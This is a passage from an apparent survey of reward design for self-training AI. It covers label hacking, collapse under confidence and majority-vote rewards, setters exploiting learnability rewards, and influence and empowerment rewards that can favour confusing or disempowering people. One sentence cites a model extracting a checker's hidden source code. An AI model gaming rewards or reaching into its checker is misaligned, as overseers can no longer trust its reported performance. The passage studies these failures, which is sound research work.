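In preliminary experiments, the generator wrote simple, generic puzzles and listed the requested skills in their descriptions, although solving the puzzles did not require those skills. The labeller assigned the skills listed in the descriptions, so ACES filed easy puzzles under rare combinations of skills. Pourcel and colleagues call this label hacking.

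The error then spread. The only puzzle in a rare category was more likely to be chosen as an example than a puzzle in a crowded one, so the mislabelled puzzles appeared unusually often in the generator's instructions, and the generator imitated their misleading descriptions. The collection seemed to be growing more varied while it filled up with simple puzzles under impressive labels.

ACES gave instructions and examples to existing models without changing their weights, so the generator did not learn from reward to deceive the labeller. A generator might mention skills in a description simply because its instructions list them. ACES then kept and reused the descriptions that the labeller accepted, so false labels benefited from the judge's score even though no model was trained on it.

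Pourcel and colleagues addressed this by having a language model write the description separately, after seeing the puzzle and a solution but not the list of desired skills. The labeller then read the code together with this description. Dharna and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which the problem arose in an experiment that started with only three puzzles, and the labeller afterwards saw only the code. Either change stops the generator's instructions from reaching the labeller, but neither makes the labeller better at reading code.

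The labeller could make mistakes even when a puzzle's description was honest. Pourcel and colleagues labelled 60 puzzles by hand and compared their labels with the labeller's. About 71% of the skills that the labeller named were correct, and it found 75% of those that it should have named. If its mistakes were independent, all three labels would be correct on only about 36% of the puzzles to which it gave three. ACES filled up to 700 combinations of skills, more than the methods it was compared with, but some of these probably came from labelling errors.

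To check that the variety was real, Pourcel and colleagues also used other models, which convert programs into lists of numbers, to measure how far apart the puzzles were. The puzzles were more varied by these measures too. This is better evidence than the number of labels, because ACES's search did not use these models and so had not favoured puzzles that would raise these measures.

The difficulty score depends on whether proposed solutions work when run, not on anyone's opinion, so Pourcel and colleagues expected it to be harder to game. But they noticed that a puzzle could ignore the answer and accept it at random with a 1 in 50 chance. Such a puzzle would have about a 64% chance of being solved at least once in 50 attempts, and a single success would give it a difficulty of 98. They never saw this happen. They also point out that a puzzle should be hard for good reasons, but a success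 rate can't show whether it is.

### When experts judge research ideas

If language models make unreliable judges, a designer might turn to human experts, particularly for scientific ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model and 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, write proposals on the same set topics. Then 79 researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the language model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, but they thought the language model's ideas slightly less feasible.

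An idea can sound new but fail when someone carries it out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either a language model or people. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. The scores of the language model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The language model's ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. With only 43 projects, the evidence for this reversal is weaker than the evidence that the language model's scores fell further.

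Even the novelty rating fell, although the underlying idea was the same. Reviewers of a proposal have to imagine its results, and a confident description makes success easier to imagine. Judgments of finished projects are more informative because reviewers can see what was done, but they require more than 100 hours of expert work per idea, far too much for a routine reward.

*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) tested for a different weakness, plagiarism. It asked 13 experts to search for earlier work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models, instead of simply rating the documents' novelty. The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed substantially from earlier work without acknowledging it, and Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the original papers' authors. If the documents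 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 24% figure would run from about 14% to 37%. Automated plagiarism detectors were poor at catching the copied ideas, because the same method can be described in entirely different words.

None of these studies trained a language model on the experts' ratings. They show that a judgment of novelty can be wrong, but they don't show a system learning to exploit that judgment, the way an agent in NetHack learned to exploit the check for the Oracle. They do indicate that a system trained on such ratings could earn a high one for novelty by rewording a paper the reviewer hadn't read, or by proposing an experiment whose faults would emerge only when someone ran it.

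## Confidence and solvable puzzles as signs of understanding in language models

When there are no known correct answers and no reliable judge, a designer can look for signs of understanding in a language model's own output. One family of rewards favors answers that the model is confident in or gives repeatedly. Another rewards a model for writing puzzles that a solver gets right only some of the time. Both have improved models' performance on real tests, but there are also easy ways to earn them that involve no understanding.

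### Rewarding confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, a method whose only reward is how far these probabilities are from being equal. They call this self-certainty. For a response of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens,

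self-certainty = −(1 / (T × V)) Σ_i Σ_j log(V × p_ij)

where p_ij is the probability the model gives to token j at position i. If every token is equally likely, self-certainty is 0. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The correct answer doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

In one method, a language model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the more confident ones more likely. Zhao and colleagues used this method to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. Its accuracy on 500 other problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, while training with correct answers raised it to 63.6%. Its score on a programming test rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, but training with correct answers to the mathematics problems did not improve that score.

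Part of such a gain may come from learning how to respond rather than how to reason. An even smaller model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on school-level word problems, but at first it wrote repetitive nonsense when given questions in a chat format.

### Longer answers, then shorter ones

In one experiment, a fixed copy of the original model calculated the self-certainty of the training model's answers. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so a familiar passage can raise it without improving the answer. If 300 tokens average 15, adding 300 that average 25 raises the score to 20.

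The trick did not appear when the scoring model changed along with the model in training. Zhao and colleagues concluded that this arrangement prevents gaming, but later studies found otherwise. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) trained three models with Intuitor. All three improved at first, but then their accuracy fell sharply, even though their certainty could keep rising.

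*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that several rewards for certainty helped early in training but then made programming answers shorter. The average response fell from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, while a comparison model trained with a standard method still wrote about 5,300. According to the paper, shorter responses earned higher certainty regardless of how hard the problem was. Updating the scorer had blocked one way to raise average certainty, but the model could also raise it by leaving out the uncertain parts of its reasoning.

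Other measures of confidence fail in similar ways. Zhao and colleagues tried rewarding the logarithm of the whole response's probability. Each additional token can only lower that probability, and the responses rapidly became shorter. When they divided the logarithm by the number of tokens, the model wrote overly long responses.

### Rewarding agreement

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, reward agreement between a model's answers. The model answers the same question many times, and the most common final answer, y, serves as the label. An answer ŷ_i then earns

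R(ŷ_i, y) = 1 if ŷ_i = y, and otherwise 0

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model trains on the test questions without seeing their answers. TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The model's average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly.

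The danger is easy to see with a single problem. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the model produces ten samples:

| Answer | Samples | Reward for each | Reward minus the average of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (wrong) | 6 | 1 | +0.4 |
| 12 (correct) | 3 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 20 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |

Training makes answers with a positive number in the last column more likely and the others less likely. In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, an update with a step size of 1 raises the probability of 17 from 60% to about 69% and lowers that of 12 from 30% to about 23%, so 17 is even more likely to win the next vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward eventually drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct.

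Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on the AIME even though its majority answer was initially right on only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues explain this partly by what they call a "Lucky Hit": when the label is wrong, a wrong answer that differs from it still correctly earns 0. If the ten samples had contained two 17s, one 12 and seven other answers, seven of the ten rewards would have been correct, compared with only one in the table. At the start of training on the AIME, 92% of the rewards were correct.

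The 92% figure is less impressive than it looks. A model with 12.9% accuracy is wrong 87% of the time, so a reward of 0 for every answer would be correct 87% of the time and teach the model nothing. When the majority answer is wrong, every answer that gets a reward of 1 is also wrong.

### When wrong votes cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a better explanation of how wrong labels affect training. Each training step adds up the weight changes computed from many problems and applies the total to the model's weights. With 64 to 128 problems in a step, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and wrong labels matter mainly when they push the model in the same direction.

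In one model's first training step, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still increased the expected true reward on 82% of them.

They also made some correct rewards wrong on purpose and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the one from correct rewards. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means they point in broadly opposite directions. The researchers either chose the rewards at random or applied the same rule to every problem, changing the rewards for the longest correct and the shortest incorrect responses:

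| Share of rewards made wrong | Cosine, chosen at random | Cosine, chosen by the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The estimates correct for sampling noise, so they can slightly exceed 1. Majority voting on the same responses gave 0.997, because its errors were mostly specific to individual problems. Intuitor, which favours confident answers to every problem, gave 0.902 because its errors have a shared direction.

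This makes the example with ten samples less alarming if the other problems in the batch have different errors, but not if one misconception affects many problems at once. Training with correct answers still worked better than training with voting. After 20 steps, the model's majority answer was right on 84.5% of 500 test problems with correct answers and 77.2% with voting, compared with 74.7% before training. These runs were short, and Wilson and colleagues don't claim that errors would keep cancelling in longer ones.

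### The same answer to every question

The easiest way to earn a reward for agreement is to give the same answer to every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw Qwen2.5-Math-7B learn to do this when they trained it with majority votes on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on other tests initially rose about as fast as it did when trained with correct answers. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward for agreement rose sharply. By then the model was writing essentially random tokens followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question.

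*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which a model still reasoned correctly but gave wrong answers. Asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 g of water, the model correctly calculated 68.4 g, then gave its final answer as 0. It did the same with a problem about a spinning wheel. The vote counted only final answers, and all the model's samples ended in 0, so each earned the full reward without using the result the model had worked out. A collapse in accuracy therefore doesn't always mean that the model has forgotten how to solve the problems.

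Training on a small set of questions seems to be safer. When Shafayat and colleagues used the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, accuracy levelled off but didn't collapse. They suggest that the model quickly settled on one answer to each problem, after which all its samples earned the same reward and it had nothing more to learn. On a large set, the model keeps meeting new problems where it can earn more reward by becoming more consistent.

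*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that, in a simplified mathematical model, the chance of collapse rose from 0 to 1 as the set of problems grew by a factor of three or four. The critical size ranged from 189 to 8,740 problems, depending on how confident the simulated learner was at the start. In the runs that collapsed, the learner's own reward reached 0.999 while its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

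All the problems share one set of weights, which can explain both the early gains and the collapse. Mistakes that differ from problem to problem push the weights in different directions and largely cancel out. Always answering 0 increases agreement on every problem, so the updates towards it add up.

### Fixed labels and other ways to delay collapse

Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by testing the model on a small sample with known answers, equal to 1% of DAPO. This works well but needs some correct answers, which the method was supposed to avoid. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. They could pick these without the answers by choosing the problems on which the original model's samples agreed most often.

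A third remedy was to collect the majority answers from the original model once and never update them. This made training more stable, whereas a fixed scorer had made self-certainty easier to game. Fixed labels reward only one particular answer to each question, so answering 0 every time fails wherever the label isn't 0, but a fixed self-certainty scorer gives a number to any text, so the model can search for text that scores well. However, the original model's mistakes stay in the fixed labels even when a majority vote by the trained model could correct them.

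*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares many rewards that models compute for themselves and reports that all eventually failed, whatever the training settings. It argues that these rewards all work by amplifying the preferences a model already has, which helps when the model's confident answers tend to be correct and does harm otherwise. It concludes that such rewards can't keep creating new abilities but are still useful for drawing out existing knowledge on small sets of test questions.

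The repeated collapses support that conclusion, but "amplifying existing preferences" has to be read broadly. Wilson and colleagues looked at 66 hard test problems on which a model's majority answer was wrong. After 20 steps of training on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as expected from resampling alone. So training did more than strengthen the model's most common answer to each question. The knowledge that training drew on may still have been in the model from the start, spread across different problems.

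Combining rewards doesn't remove the incentive to collapse either. *Two is better than one* (2026) found that rewarding self-certainty alone reduced responses to templates of about 100 tokens, and proposes adding a reward for agreement. But a model that confidently gives the same short answer to everything would score well on both rewards, so something else has to prevent this collapse.

### Paying a model to write puzzles

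Training on a fixed set of questions also limits what a model can learn, because it needs harder questions as it improves. In Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues presented in 2025, one language model is both the setter, which writes programming puzzles, and the solver. A program runs the code to check the solutions. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the setter earns the learnability reward

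r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and otherwise 0

With eight attempts, a puzzle that the solver gets right once earns the setter 0.875, and one it gets right seven times earns 0.125. A puzzle that it always or never solves earns nothing. This makes sense because training usually compares each attempt with the average for the same puzzle, so the solver learns nothing when every attempt gets the same reward.

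The formula measures how often the solver succeeds now, not whether it gets better, as learning progress does. A setter can exploit this difference by writing a program that scrambles a number thoroughly and returns 0, 1, 2 or 3. The program always gives the same output for the same input, so the checker can verify the answer. But if the solver can't run code and the scrambling is too long to follow by hand, it can only guess, and it will be right a quarter of the time however long it trains.

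To see how well this pays, let p be the solver's true chance of success and n the number of attempts. The setter's expected reward is

E[r] = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The second term removes the cases in which every attempt fails. For eight attempts, the expected reward peaks at 0.65, when p is about 0.26. A solver guessing blindly among four options also earns the setter 0.65 to two decimal places, so the setter can get nearly the maximum reward with puzzles that teach nothing. This resembles the noisy television problem, although nothing in these puzzles is random. A designer could ban standard scrambling functions, but the setter could build a new one from ordinary arithmetic.

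The ACES puzzle collection showed that a language model can fill a dataset with simple puzzles under impressive labels. Later self-play systems that had no program to check answers faced a further problem. In R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, a setter writes mathematics problems and the solver's majority answer is treated as correct. The setter's reward is highest when about half of the solver's answers agree with the majority. As the problems got harder, the majority answer was wrong more often, so the solver trained on more wrong answers. An ambiguous question can also divide the solver's answers, and it then earns the setter the same reward as a hard one.

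### A puzzle that only one agent can solve

PAIRED, a method that Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives the setter a different reward. It was designed for agents that act in simulated environments such as mazes. The setter builds a maze, and two agents, called the protagonist and the antagonist, both try to reach the goal. The setter's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

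regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

If reaching the goal is worth 1, the setter's reward is 0 − 0 = 0 for an impossible maze, where neither agent reaches the goal, and 1 − 1 = 0 for a trivial one, where both do. The reward also averages 0 for a puzzle on which both agents can only guess. The setter's average reward is positive only when the antagonist succeeds more often than the protagonist, which shows that the task is possible and that the protagonist has something to learn.

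The same formula rewards the setter for any task that is easy for one agent and hard for the other, whatever the reason. For example, the antagonist might tend to turn left at a fork and the protagonist right, with time to explore only one side. The setter can then earn a reward of 1 by putting the goal on the left, even though neither agent is better at finding its way through mazes. The protagonist will learn to turn left, which closes the gap, and the setter then has to find another difference between their habits. Some of these differences will reflect a useful skill that the protagonist lacks, but the setter gets the same reward for those that don't.

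Dennis and colleagues proved that if all three agents reach an equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own policy, the protagonist's policy minimizes its greatest possible regret. Such a policy would handle every solvable maze about as well as any single policy can. But training doesn't necessarily reach an equilibrium, and until it does, the setter can keep looking for differences in habit.

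### What a checker can and cannot certify

A program or proof checker that verifies answers is a much better proxy for correctness than confidence or agreement. A model that answers 0 to every question fails most of these checks, however confident it sounds. Even partial checking helps. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular but wrong answer gains votes in each round of TTRL, and how checking answers with a tool can correct the label. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports preliminary evidence that rewards based on verification might avoid the limit it found for rewards based on confidence.

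A checker has to be sound and inaccessible to the model, as GPT-5.6 Sol's extraction of hidden source code showed. It checks a proof only against the problem as written. If a setter leaves out a condition by mistake, the checker may accept a valid proof of something much easier than the setter intended.

A checker also cannot determine whether a problem is worth solving. A setter could keep asking for the product of two ten-digit numbers for as long as the solver sometimes makes a mistake. The answers would be easy to verify, and if the solver steadily improved, even a reward for learning progress would encourage these problems, although a calculator already solves them perfectly. A proof checker would likewise accept any number of correct theorems unconnected to anything else in mathematics.

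Herrmann and Schmidhuber divide self-improvement into two phases: learning from the available problems and generating new ones. They think researchers understand the first phase well, but they call the second an open problem because the system has to choose problems that are new to it and that it can learn from. Those two criteria aren't enough for a designer who wants useful discoveries. They rule out the scrambled-number puzzle, but long multiplication can meet them without being a useful discovery.

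## Rewards for influencing, empowering or complementing a partner

Unlike an agent solving endless multiplication problems whose answers nobody needs, an agent with a partner may have a useful purpose, because the partner presumably wants something. Researchers have tried to measure good partnership by the pair's joint score, the agent's influence on its partner, the options available to the partner, and how the agent responds to the partner's right and wrong answers. None of these measures depends on the partner's rating, so they don't directly reward sycophancy, but an agent can do well on every one of them without helping its partner.

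### Sharing the task reward

The simplest approach is to give both partners the same task reward. If the agent follows policy π and its partner follows policy ρ, their expected joint return is S(π, ρ). Researchers often use self-play, which pairs the agent with a copy of itself to maximise S(π, π), so the agent never trains with a partner that behaves differently.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested such agents in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, which earns both of them 20 points. Self-play had already produced agents that beat experts at competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake only helps the agent. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players,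 especially if the agent was counting on the partner to make the best move. In one example, an agent chooses a path on which it expects 8 points but gets only 1 because its partner goes the wrong way.

The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a program that imitated human players. With 60 real people, the pattern was the same but weaker, partly because people learned to work around the agent's habits. In one kitchen, the agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup there while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it would only go round in one direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way. An agent trained with an imitation of human play used both pots and could lead or follow.

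Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that this agent might have benefited from encountering more varied situations, whether or not its training partner resembled a person. *OvercookedV2* (2025) supports that explanation, at least for AI partners. It finds that most of the performance gap between playing with a copy and playing with an unfamiliar agent comes from situations missing from training, and that adding more of these situations to training nearly closed the gap.

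Results with people have also improved. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that in the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with its agent than with an expert human partner, although the evidence was only just significant (p = 0.045). In 2025 Kunal Jha and colleagues trained a self-play agent in many different kitchens, as Carroll and colleagues had suggested, and found that it could work well with people it had never met. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, went on to vary both the kitchens and the partners:

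1. Several agents train by self-play in randomly generated kitchens. Copies saved early, midway and late in training serve as partners of different skill.
2. A new agent trains with these partners, again in generated kitchens.
3. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner.

In a study with 73 people, this agent scored significantly higher than five other agents, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never seen the two kitchens used in the study, although four of the other agents had trained in them. The agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. With a well-trained partner, it dropped its onion in the nearest pot, but with a beginner, it tended to use the pot that needed one more onion, so that at least one soup got cooked.

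All these agents were rewarded for delivering soup, just as in 2019. The improvement came from better training, so the reward did not cause the earlier failures. But better training cannot make up for what the reward leaves out, such as a partner's preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to cook tomato soup, which takes many extra moves in that kitchen. An agent that has only learned to cook onion soup efficiently spoils the player's plan. The paper proposes training agents with partners who have such preferences, but the designer has to anticipate those preferences.

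The joint score also doesn't depend on who does the work. Carroll and colleagues suspect that mixed teams of people and AI agents succeeded in earlier games because of the agents' individual skill. A fast enough agent could cook every soup itself while the person did nothing, and the pair would still get the full score for collaboration. In one of their kitchens, a poorly trained agent did the opposite and left most of the hard work to the simulated human.

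### Influencing what a partner does

To reward interaction itself, a designer can measure how much the agent changes its partner's behaviour. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare the partner's probable actions given what the agent did with their average over everything the agent might have done:

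influence = Σ_b p(b | a, s) · log₂ [ p(b | a, s) / p(b | s) ]

Here a is the agent's action, b is the partner's and s is the situation. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, applied to a partner's actions instead of the agent's beliefs. An agent with several partners earns the sum over all of them, which the designer multiplies by a chosen weight and adds to the agent's task reward.

Suppose the agent flips a fair coin to decide whether to go left or right, and its partner copies it. The partner's action is certain once the agent has moved, but 50:50 when averaged over both coin results. The agent therefore earns log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit at every step, whether or not the copying helps anyone. It would earn the same if the partner always did the opposite, as a person might to avoid a robot that lunges at random to the left or right. But if the agent always goes left and the partner always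 follows, the influence is 0 because the partner's behaviour never differs from its average, so the formula rewards an erratic leader more than a reliable one.

In practice, the reward worked better than this suggests. Jaques and colleagues used two games in which each agent earns its own reward by collecting apples, but the group does better if everyone cooperates. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. Groups that included agents with the influence reward collected more apples in both games, and in the other game, Harvest, agents without it hardly learned at all. One influential agent in Cleanup moved only to go after an apple, so another agent, which couldn't see as far, could tell from its movements that an apple was nearby.

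Jaques and colleagues concede that an agent might also influence others in ways that aren't cooperative. In a second experiment, they let the agents send each other symbols that had no fixed meaning and applied the influence reward only to the choice of symbol. The listener's movements were still trained on the apples it collected, so it had no reason to respond to a symbol that didn't help it. Agents that were influenced more tended to collect more apples, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. In Cleanup, the symbols worked best when influence was the only reward for choosing them.

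The listener provides this protection, not the reward formula. A listener needs repeated encounters to learn which speakers to ignore, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that their result might not hold for a single encounter. It also wouldn't hold for a person who follows bad advice and never finds out that it was bad.

*Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) describes how a suggestion can do harm in a logic puzzle. Four cards show U, S, 8 and 9, and the players must decide which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is U and 9. If one player plans to turn over only U and a partner persuades them to add the 8, the partner has influenced the decision but only added an irrelevant card.

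Nath and Krishnaswamy train language models to resist such suggestions with a penalty that is almost the reverse of an influence reward. The penalty grows with the difference between a model's normal response to a suggestion and its response when the prompt states that the suggestion won't help. On the card puzzle, their models reached 0.88 accuracy, compared with 0.82 for the best alternative. The penalty has to be moderate, because at five times the best weight, the models favored consistency over solving the puzzle.

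They also tried rewarding the models for agreeing, which two partners can always do by adopting the same mistake. In preliminary experiments, this reward often made the answers less correct.

An agent may be able to gain influence just by staying near its partner. In their third experiment, Jaques and colleagues gave the reward only when the partner was in view, and noted that this might encourage agents to stay close together. They also cite game characters that Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues designed to maximise the effect of their actions on the player's future state. These characters tended to stay near the player.

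### Giving a partner more options

A designer can also reward the agent for how much control its partner has. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this called empowerment:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is the person's choice of action, S′ is the state some time later, and I is the mutual information between them, which is the number of bits of information S′ gives about A. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the person could choose each action. If each action always leads to the same state, empowerment is the logarithm (base 2) of the number of states the person can reach. Someone who can walk into any of four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, and someone who can reach eight has 3. If a broken lift took them to a random room whichever button they pressed, they would have 0 bits, however many rooms there were.

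An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment doesn't need to know what they want. Yuqing Du and colleagues (2020) and Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) used approximations of empowerment to build assistants that could help simulated users without a model of their goals. This is an advantage over rewarding the joint score in Overcooked, because an assistant that keeps both onions and tomatoes within reach lets the cook choose the soup.

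But empowerment counts every reachable state equally. If the assistant unlocks four more rooms, it earns a bit even if the rooms are empty and nobody will ever enter them. It earns nothing for fetching a book that the person could already have fetched. Some kinds of help lower the reward. A passenger on a plane has very few options until it lands, so an assistant that looks one hour ahead would earn more by making the person miss the flight.

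Many systems replace the maximum with the actions the person is likely to take, which gives effective empowerment. Taken literally, this version can reward the assistant for confusing people. Someone who knows their keys are in the kitchen goes straight there, so their choice carries 0 bits. If the assistant hides the keys and the person searches four rooms at random, the figure rises to 2 bits. A designer can avoid this by calculating the figure from random movements instead of the person's own.

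### When a bystander loses control

An assistant that gives one person more options may take them away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in small simulated worlds of 5 by 5 squares. Each world contains a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, which then moves somewhere else. The assistant's reward depends only on the user. Yang and colleagues measure the effect on the bystander as

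disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a random assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

where both terms add up (discounted) effective empowerment over a whole run. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and counted those in which the result was positive. For comparison, they also trained assistants to infer the user's goal and help with that:

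| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows, where the assistant has the most power. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant helping with an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and therefore freezes the bystander. The calculation of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant rewarded for empowerment has less to gain from freezing them. Rewarding empowerment was therefore safer for bystanders in these cases, though it still reduced their control in more than a quarter of the layouts.

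The harm took several forms. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left the bystander trapped behind a box in a corner. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant had nothing to gain by moving the box. The percentages count any loss of empowerment, however small, so they don't show how serious the harm was. The simulated people also followed fixed rules, whereas a real bystander might complain or find a way round.

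One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment, but this protects the bystander only when the bystander would lose more than the user would gain. Suppose each person can reach four rooms, and moving a box would let the user reach eight but confine the bystander to one. The user would gain 1 bit and the bystander would lose 2, so the assistant would leave the box alone. If moving the box would instead let the user reach 32 rooms, the user would gain 3 bits, so the assistant would move it and confine the bystander.

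Yang and colleagues tried this remedy on 106 layouts in which an assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and had no significant effect in the rest. It also significantly reduced the number of goals the user reached. The reward could weight the user and the bystander unequally, but the definition of empowerment doesn't determine whose options should count for more.

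### Preserving right answers and correcting wrong ones

When a problem has a correct answer, a designer can measure help more directly. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, set two requirements for an AI that advises a person. The person proposes a shortlist H of possible answers, and the AI replies with its own shortlist C. If Y is the correct answer, the requirements for a single exchange are

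counterfactual harm: P(Y not in C | Y in H) ≤ ε

complementarity: P(Y in C | Y not in H) ≥ 1 − δ

The first limits how often the AI drops a correct answer the person already had. The second requires the AI to supply a minimum share of the answers the person missed. The user chooses ε and δ.

Suppose a doctor's shortlist contains the right diagnosis in 80 of 100 cases. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, the AI may drop at most 4 of those 80 and must supply at least 10 of the other 20, so its shortlist is right in at least 86 cases. The pair needn't do better than either would alone, which is what complementarity usually means. If the AI's own shortlist would have been right in 90 cases, 86 is a step backwards. And if the doctor is right in 95 cases, the same limits allow the AI to drop almost 5 correct diagnoses and add only 2 or 3. In general, the limits guarantee a net gain over a person who is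 right with probability p only if

(1 − p)(1 − δ) > pε

For these limits, p has to be below about 91%, so an expert needs a stricter limit on harm than a beginner does.

An AI could satisfy both requirements by listing every possible diagnosis. In the version for a single exchange, Noorani and colleagues prevent this by looking for the shortest average list that meets the limits. In a longer conversation, the AI's replies affect what the person proposes next, so they use a different method:

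1. The user defines when each requirement applies. For example, harm might count only if the person has named the correct answer in two rounds running.
2. The AI gives each possible answer a score of 1 minus its estimated probability, and lists the answer if the score is no higher than a threshold. There is one threshold for answers covered by the harm rule and another for those covered by the complementarity rule.
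3. After each problem, someone reveals the correct answer, and the program adjusts each threshold:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (error − target)

The error is 1 if the AI broke the requirement and 0 if it didn't. η sets the step size, and the threshold never falls below 0. With a target of 0.05, each error raises the threshold by 0.95η and each problem without an error lowers it by 0.05η. These changes cancel out when the AI makes one error in every 20 problems. Noorani and colleagues prove that over T problems the error rate exceeds its target by at most (1 + η)/(ηT), which is about 0.01 for η = 0.1 and 1,000 problems.

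The proof requires no assumptions about the person or the AI, so it holds even for an AI whose scores are uninformative. If the AI gave every answer the same score, the thresholds would add or remove whole groups of answers regardless of which one was correct, and the error rates would still stay near or below their targets. This version does not guarantee short lists.

The error rates in the longer version are also shares of all problems, not just those where the requirement applies. If the doctor misses 20 diagnoses in 100, a complementarity target of 0.5 allows 50 failures, so the AI could miss all 20 as well. A user who wanted the AI to supply half of the missing diagnoses would have to set the target at 0.1, and would need to know beforehand how often the doctor is wrong.

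Noorani and colleagues tested whether the two error rates matter to people's decisions. They showed 50 participants a cluttered picture for one second and asked how many shapes of a certain kind it contained. The participants answered with a range of three numbers, saw the AI's list, looked at the picture again for half a second and revised their range. With one version of the AI, people who started with the correct number in their range dropped it 35.3% of the time when the AI made a harm error and 5.1% of the time when it didn't. With another version, people who had missed the correct number found it 35.8% of the time when the AI listed it and 6.4% of the time when it didn't.

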